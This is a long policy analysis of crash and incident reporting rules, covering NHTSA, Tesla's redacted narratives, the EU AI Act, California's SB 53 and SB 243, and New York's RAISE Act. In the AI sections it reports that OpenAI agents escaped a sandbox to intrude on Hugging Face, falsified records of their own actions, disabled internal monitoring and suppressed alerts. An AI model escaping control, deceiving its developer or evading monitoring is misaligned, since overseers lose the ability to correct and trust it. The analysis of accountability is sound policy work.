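One of Donald Trump's transition teams recommended scrapping the crash-reporting order in late 2024 (Consumer Reports, 2025), but in 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for three more years. The agency received 14 comments on the request and changed nothing. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA declined to add mileage, near misses or independent checks of what companies report. It also turned down a request from the car industry's main trade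 association to count the five-day reporting deadline in business days.

### California's reports and the NTSB's limits on comment

California had its own rules long before the federal order. A company testing automated cars there must send the DMV a report within ten days of any collision that causes damage, injury or death, and the DMV posts the reports online. Companies that carry passengers also send the utilities commission reports that include the miles they drive. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass that notice on to the DMV. These rules apply to companies with permits for automated driving, so they don't cover the driver-assistance software in customers' cars.

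NHTSA wrote in May that a key aim of its policy is to replace "an onerous patchwork" of such state rules. Virginia's transport department warned in its comments that weakening the federal order could instead lead more states to start their own programmes.

The NTSB's rules restrict companies' public statements instead of requiring them. A company that joins an investigation as a party can supply experts and see evidence as it comes in. In return, it may not publish what the investigation finds before the board does, unless safety urgently requires it. The board's main sanction is to withdraw party status, as it did to Tesla in the Huang crash investigation.

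The restriction makes it harder for a company to give a selective account, because it can't release the evidence that favors it while the board still holds the rest. It also delays publication, as Tesla complained, though the board usually issues a preliminary report much sooner. The restriction would not have stopped Cruise's statement, which came out within hours and relied on the company's own information.

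### Redacted narratives

A crash report contains a free-text narrative in which the company describes what happened before, during and after the crash. This is the natural place to record something like the dragging of a pedestrian. The narrative is one of three fields that a company may claim as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for.

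NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the specific words that need protection. But according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency must keep properly claimed text secret until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Even an overly broad claim therefore keeps text secret until the agency rejects it. A company could tell NHTSA everything, which Cruise failed to do, and still keep all of it from the public.

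Tesla has redacted its crash narratives more than any other company. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla had blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used Waymo's readable narratives to sort its driverless cars' crashes, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can do the same for Autopilot.

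Lambert has tried to recover details that Tesla redacts from its crash reports by matching the fields it leaves visible, such as the city, the car model and the time, with local news of fatal crashes. One match was a crash in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member, after a Tesla crossed a highway median. Tesla's report recorded that its driver-assistance system was engaged, and the company redacted the rest (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

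"Engaged" is weak evidence of fault, because the system may have switched off up to 30 seconds before the crash, or the driver may have overridden it, as the NTSB found in Katy, Texas. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two other fatal crashes, Teslas with driver assistance engaged were standing still in live traffic lanes. The software might have braked for no reason, or it might have stopped because the driver wasn't responding to alerts, as Tesla designed it to do. The narratives might show why the cars stopped, possibly in Tesla's favour.

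For about a year, Tesla was the only robotaxi company to redact every narrative in its crash reports. It released all 17 narratives in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so the redactions had hidden a fairly good record.

The narratives also contained facts that the other fields had not revealed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes caused by remote operators. In July 2025 one operator took over a stuck robotaxi in Austin and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Without the narratives, a reader would have blamed the automated system for these human errors. Electrek (2026) reported that when a remote operator crashed a car in Houston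 at 2 mph, Tesla recorded this in a publicly readable field.

Tesla defended its redactions in 2025, when the Washington Post was suing NHTSA for the withheld data, by arguing that rivals could use the data to work out how well each version of its hardware and software performs. Waymo made a similar argument in 2022, when it went to court to stop California's DMV from releasing parts of its permit application, including details of how it analyses collisions. Waymo won. Companies have secrets worth protecting, and a competitor could learn a good deal from a few thousand crash narratives with version numbers attached.

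The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for the narrative than for the version number, which Tesla could withhold separately. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever," be confidential. Police and witnesses already know many of them. Waymo competes in the same market and discloses its narratives, and Tesla's robotaxi business has done so since May. By September 2026, readers could learn from The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* that one of its cars in Dallas had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph and that a passenger said they had sought medical care. Tesla still withholds the narratives of fatal crashes that happened while its driver-assistance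 software was on.

### Crashes without mileage, and harm without a crash

Even complete narratives would not show which system is safest, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, but Lambert himself acknowledges that Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with such systems than any other company's customers.

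Tesla's cars also send data to the company after a crash, while other makers may not learn of one unless a customer complains. The NTSB found that Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later from the board's investigators. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford was collecting data from its cars, but the programme wasn't built to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to detect incidents to be required to find and report them. NHTSA kept its existing definition, under which a company must report an incident only once it receives notice of it, so a company that avoids looking for incidents can end up reporting fewer of them.

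Without mileage data, outsiders have to rely on company figures. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune in February, used Tesla's figures while the company's crash narratives were still secret. Its calculation could not separate crashes the software caused from those in which someone else hit a Tesla.

Companies can defend themselves with figures that federal crash reports leave out. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi developer, over 16 crashes in Texas, citing signs of "inappropriate assertiveness". Avride replied that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, a claim that can't be checked using the crash reports. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because its software could change lanes without leaving enough room (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation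 PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*).

NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects, not a way to rank products, and that the agency can demand mileage data once it investigates. That is a good answer for investigators, who may learn more from the description of a single odd crash than from a crash rate, but it doesn't help a city decide which company to allow on its streets.

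The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving that ends without a collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death without hitting anything. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting a child, so those events weren't reportable crashes either.

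NHTSA can investigate such behaviour, but it has to learn of it some other way. In October 2026 it began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence was three video links. Tesla presumably has records of all those drives. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. That objection is reasonable, since there is no agreed definition of a near miss, but passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed emergency scene would be easy enough to define.

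### What regulators have enforced and what they have proposed

Cruise remains the clearest case of a company penalized for an incomplete crash report. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an audit into whether Tesla had filed its reports late, in some cases by months (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. An audit comes before any penalty, and a late report is less serious than a false one, but a report filed months late may be of little use to an investigator who needs fresh evidence.

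Most of the stronger federal rules are still plans. The order expires in 2028, and NHTSA intends to replace it with a permanent regulation. That regulation might require fleet numbers and mileage and cover more kinds of incident, according to Mondaq, but the agency had not published a proposal as of May 2026. This year it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme under which companies would have accepted closer review of their automated vehicles (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In July it was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

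Other countries tie reporting more closely to permission to sell. European Union rules from 2022 require makers of fully automated vehicles to report safety-critical events to the authorities after approval. The public doesn't necessarily see more. Popa found that the file on the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software is sealed. A United Nations working party has drafted a global regulation on automated driving, and NHTSA asked for comments on it (*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*).

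Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to addressing what Cruise did. Under the Act, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information the regulator has required. Sentences are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can also be liable. A company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, but this would have been hard for Cruise because so many of its staff knew about the dragging.

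The Act also creates inspectors who will investigate incidents to prevent further harm, not to assign blame, much as Britain's air and rail accident branches do. They will have powers to enter premises and seize evidence, so they won't have to rely on what a company chooses to show them on a video call. The scheme won't bind companies until it is fully in force, which the government plans for the second half of 2027.

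## Reporting rules for AI models and chatbots

When a robotaxi kills someone in the United States, its operator must report the death to NHTSA within five days, whether or not it accepts blame. No federal rule requires a similar report when a chatbot user dies or an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. California has a reporting law for developers of the most powerful models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has the most extensive rules, but it has postponed the part that would cover most scoring and matching software.

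| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it, and when | What the public sees | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority, within 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing required | Set by member states | In practice, starts in December 2027 |
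| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Nothing required | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation | In force; the state put the Hugging Face intrusion below the threshold |
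| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | An office in the state's financial regulator, within 72 hours | A yearly report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | No incident needed; operators count referrals to crisis services each year | Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | The office posts the data online | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher | In force, but no reports due yet |

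### The European Union's two duties

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps police identify suspects. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the national market surveillance authority of serious incidents, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) explains. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other incidents, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). They may send an incomplete report first. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

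The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm. The word "indirectly" weakens a company's argument that its software only gives advice. If a facial recognition system in Europe led police to arrest the wrong man, as happened to Robert Williams in Detroit, a detective's decision to make the arrest would not by itself remove the duty to report.

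The Article 73 reporting duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Until then, Article 73 will apply to almost nothing. The guidance has also moved slowly. The public consultation on the draft closed in November 2025, and the European Commission still listed the final version as in preparation when it proposed amending the Act that month.

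A general chatbot is not high-risk by default, so a death linked to ChatGPT would normally fall under Article 55 instead. That article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, and must then send updates until they have resolved the incident. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, but Article 55 binds all four.

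The code's five-day category covers cyberattacks, so it seems to fit OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion, though OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't serious enough. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because neither the Act nor the code requires reports to be published. A spokesperson said only that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

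Deaths raise the harder problem of causation. A developer that believes its chatbot did not contribute to a suicide may conclude that it has nothing to report. The code tries to prevent this by also covering cases where the developer thinks a link is reasonably likely. According to act legal, the European Commission has added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps, though a report could still be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer.

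### SB 53 and the Hugging Face intrusion

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

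Much of the definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses to mean a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

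| What counts as a critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results | No reported theft of weights, and no injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack by escaped agents, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
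| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Only the fourth clause requires no actual harm. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, although KQED reported that it expressly covers the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, and METR found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions.

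Mission Local (2026) reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings later that month, so Snow spoke before the best evidence for the fourth clause was public. The state could reasonably give the same answer today, because it would have to decide whether the falsified records showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 provides no way to measure that.

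In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, which fits the fourth clause better. Boone reports that the agents could also suppress alerts. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, but the state would still have to find deception and increased risk. Outsiders again cannot know whether OpenAI reported it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

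At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

SB 53 would not have covered the chatbot deaths either. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, far below the threshold of 50. The statute does not define "loss of control", but a court would be unlikely to apply the term to a chatbot that gave a suicidal teenager a dangerous answer.

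### The author's criticism

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The newer bill was also weakened in the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

In July 2026, just after the intrusion became public, Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and could benefit from being proved right about AI risk, but the older bill's text partly supports his claim. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls, even if no one was hurt, and developers would have had 72 hours to report. However, the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of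 a much larger harm, so OpenAI could have contested that bill's threshold too.

SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that supported the bill, told Mission Local that audits could have helped prevent such incidents. An auditor with a legal mandate could have asked whether OpenAI's staff followed their own procedures, a question METR had agreed not to examine.

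The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is only partly true. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year to three definitions that determine what counts as a frontier model and which developers the law covers. It does not require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, though the department may still suggest changing it.

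The same law defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly in its whistleblower protections. There, the theft of model weights counts even if it leads only to property damage, whereas the reporting rules count it only if someone is hurt. An employee could therefore be responsible for a risk that the law treats as critical in one chapter but does not require the company to report under another.

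### Proposals to lower the threshold

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing as well as after release. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

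OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and also compromise that party's confidential information. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents reached five customer datasets. It would not cover agents disabling OpenAI's own monitoring, because that involves no third party. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. The definition would not cover that either if the agents took nothing confidential.

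OpenAI has used a wider test for its own notices than the legal definition. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September the company had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour. It included cases where a model got past someone's security or may have made an online service less available, even if no secret leaked. Since OpenAI can already sort incidents that way, a legislator could ask why the legal definition should be narrower.

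The request may also have helped OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), pointed out that large companies can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than smaller competitors. That is a reason to set the revenue threshold carefully, but it does not make the proposal wrong, and the intrusion had shown that the gap was real.

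In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a long report on implementing SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They defend the law's basic design, in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the results. They argue that such a law mainly produces evidence for later laws. If so, the reporting threshold matters more, because a rule that almost never triggers a report produces almost no evidence. They therefore want California to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, decide how officials should triage it, and build up the organisations that can evaluate models independently.

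One of the report's writers now works at the emergency office that receives SB 53 reports, and another works at Anthropic. A member of the report's advisory group has since joined OpenAI.

### New York and companion chatbots

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, started as a tougher bill, but amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Its main advantage is that developers must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days. But because it borrows California's idea of a critical safety incident, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside the law for the same reasons.

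California's SB 243 is the rule most relevant to the chatbot deaths. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs, and excludes ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users and remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to software. From July 2027, operators must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. An injured user can sue.

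SB 243 does not require a report when someone dies or is injured, and its yearly count of crisis referrals could mislead. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If each of these had counted as a referral, they would have added to a total that looks like a record of good behaviour. A high number could mean that the chatbot recognises distress well, that many of its users are in distress, or that it keeps repeating a hotline number to someone it is failing. The count would be more useful if companies also reported how many users the system flagged and what happened in those conversations, which no rule requires.

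### Subpoenas and deception law

Where no reporting duty applies, officials can still investigate under their general powers. These powers apply only after an incident and depend on an official deciding to act, but they can cover much more than SB 53 does.

The 15 state attorneys general who demanded answers from OpenAI in August also told it to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. In his November complaint, Bonta alleged that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

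OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for the difference, for instance if it published only the cases that affected outsiders. But the count partly answers a question KQED raised in July about how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. SB 53 had not made that number public, but an investigation did within about two months.

Bonta's suit relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that particular people saw it and relied on it, which the Tesla buyers' class action had trouble showing. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty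 would be at most $400,000, a negligible amount for the company. If it counted every Californian who read a misleading assurance, the total could be enormous.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing the two companies as part of a probe that began in the summer. Each 50-page subpoena requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them.

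The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices. An incomplete press statement could therefore be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. If the FTC had pursued Cruise for leaving out that its car dragged a pedestrian, it could have argued that people deciding whether to ride in one would want to know. Cruise could have answered that it was talking to reporters about a crash, not selling rides.

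Deception law is an imperfect substitute for a reporting rule. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company violates it. A company that promises little about safety also gives investigators fewer statements to challenge, so enforcement might encourage firms to be vague. Because officials choose which companies to investigate, those companies can complain of unfair treatment. Anthropic had warned investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. OpenAI likewise complained that California had singled it out. A rule requiring every developer to report the same events would be less open to that objection.

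SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest developers also may not misstate whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Because these bans apply even when no incident crosses the reporting threshold, they may affect company statements more than the reporting duty does.

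### Voluntary records

Several schemes collect incident reports but have no legal force. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, a standard form with 29 fields that lets different countries describe an incident in the same way. This makes reports easier to compare, but the framework doesn't require anyone to file them. The European Commission says it aims to align with the OECD's work.

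The AI Incident Database was meant to become part of a network in which companies and governments shared their own records. Its founder, Sean McGregor, concedes that this has not happened as hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he blames liability. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for a written record of harm, so the companies best able to explain a failure have the strongest reason not to write it down. Many instead keep bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

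McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liabilities. This may well make products safer, and it is realistic about how firms behave. It would also leave injured people with less evidence, and he says little about them in his post. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, where officials and companies are already used to sharing information. He points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the terms and start with voluntary reporting.

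Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry and civil society, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). It found moderate progress among the leaders and limited progress elsewhere on reporting incidents and policy violations. Companies reported some security incidents voluntarily but often overlooked wider harms to users. The public now knows more than before about how people use AI, but still does not know how common serious incidents are.

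In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This can stop an attack from spreading from one company to the next, but it does not create a forum in Bovens's sense, because competitors have no authority over one another and victims do not take part. The White House's safety framework of autumn 2026 includes commitments to outside auditing, but it is not binding, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

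### Confidential reports and public ones

The argument for confidentiality is that people report more when they risk less by doing so. Confidentiality also keeps details of unfixed flaws from attackers and private conversations from strangers. Partnership on AI objects that private disclosure alone can't create public trust. A stronger, practical objection is that outsiders can't check confidential reports. IIHS researchers could check Waymo's safety record independently because they could read its crash narratives.

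Aviation, which McGregor treats as the model, uses both methods for different events. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations. That protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the NTSB publishes its findings on accidents.

SB 53 nearly reverses aviation's approach. It keeps reports of the worst events, including deaths, confidential and requires few reports of near misses. A version closer to aviation's would collect confidential reports of agents that escape their controls without hurting anyone, and publish a short notice of each serious incident with its date, the model and the type of harm. The developer could withhold transcripts and technical details until it had fixed the flaw. This would have let Bauer-Kahan see whether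 companies were complying without reading confidential information.

Publication also protects employees who think an account is incomplete. SB 53's protections cover staff with safety duties who go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the law does not mention outside evaluators. According to Duball, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the end of September, accusing them of sharing confidential information with such evaluators, and one of the three had been its contact for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which may be true, but the dismissals still gave outside reviewers reason to expect that the next contact would be more careful.

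From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of SB 53 reports. The law covers only a handful of companies and sets a high threshold for reporting, so the first summary may cover two or three reports, or none. If the office describes a few incidents in any detail, most readers will guess which companies were involved. Researchers will learn little beyond the number of incidents if the descriptions are vague enough to prevent that.
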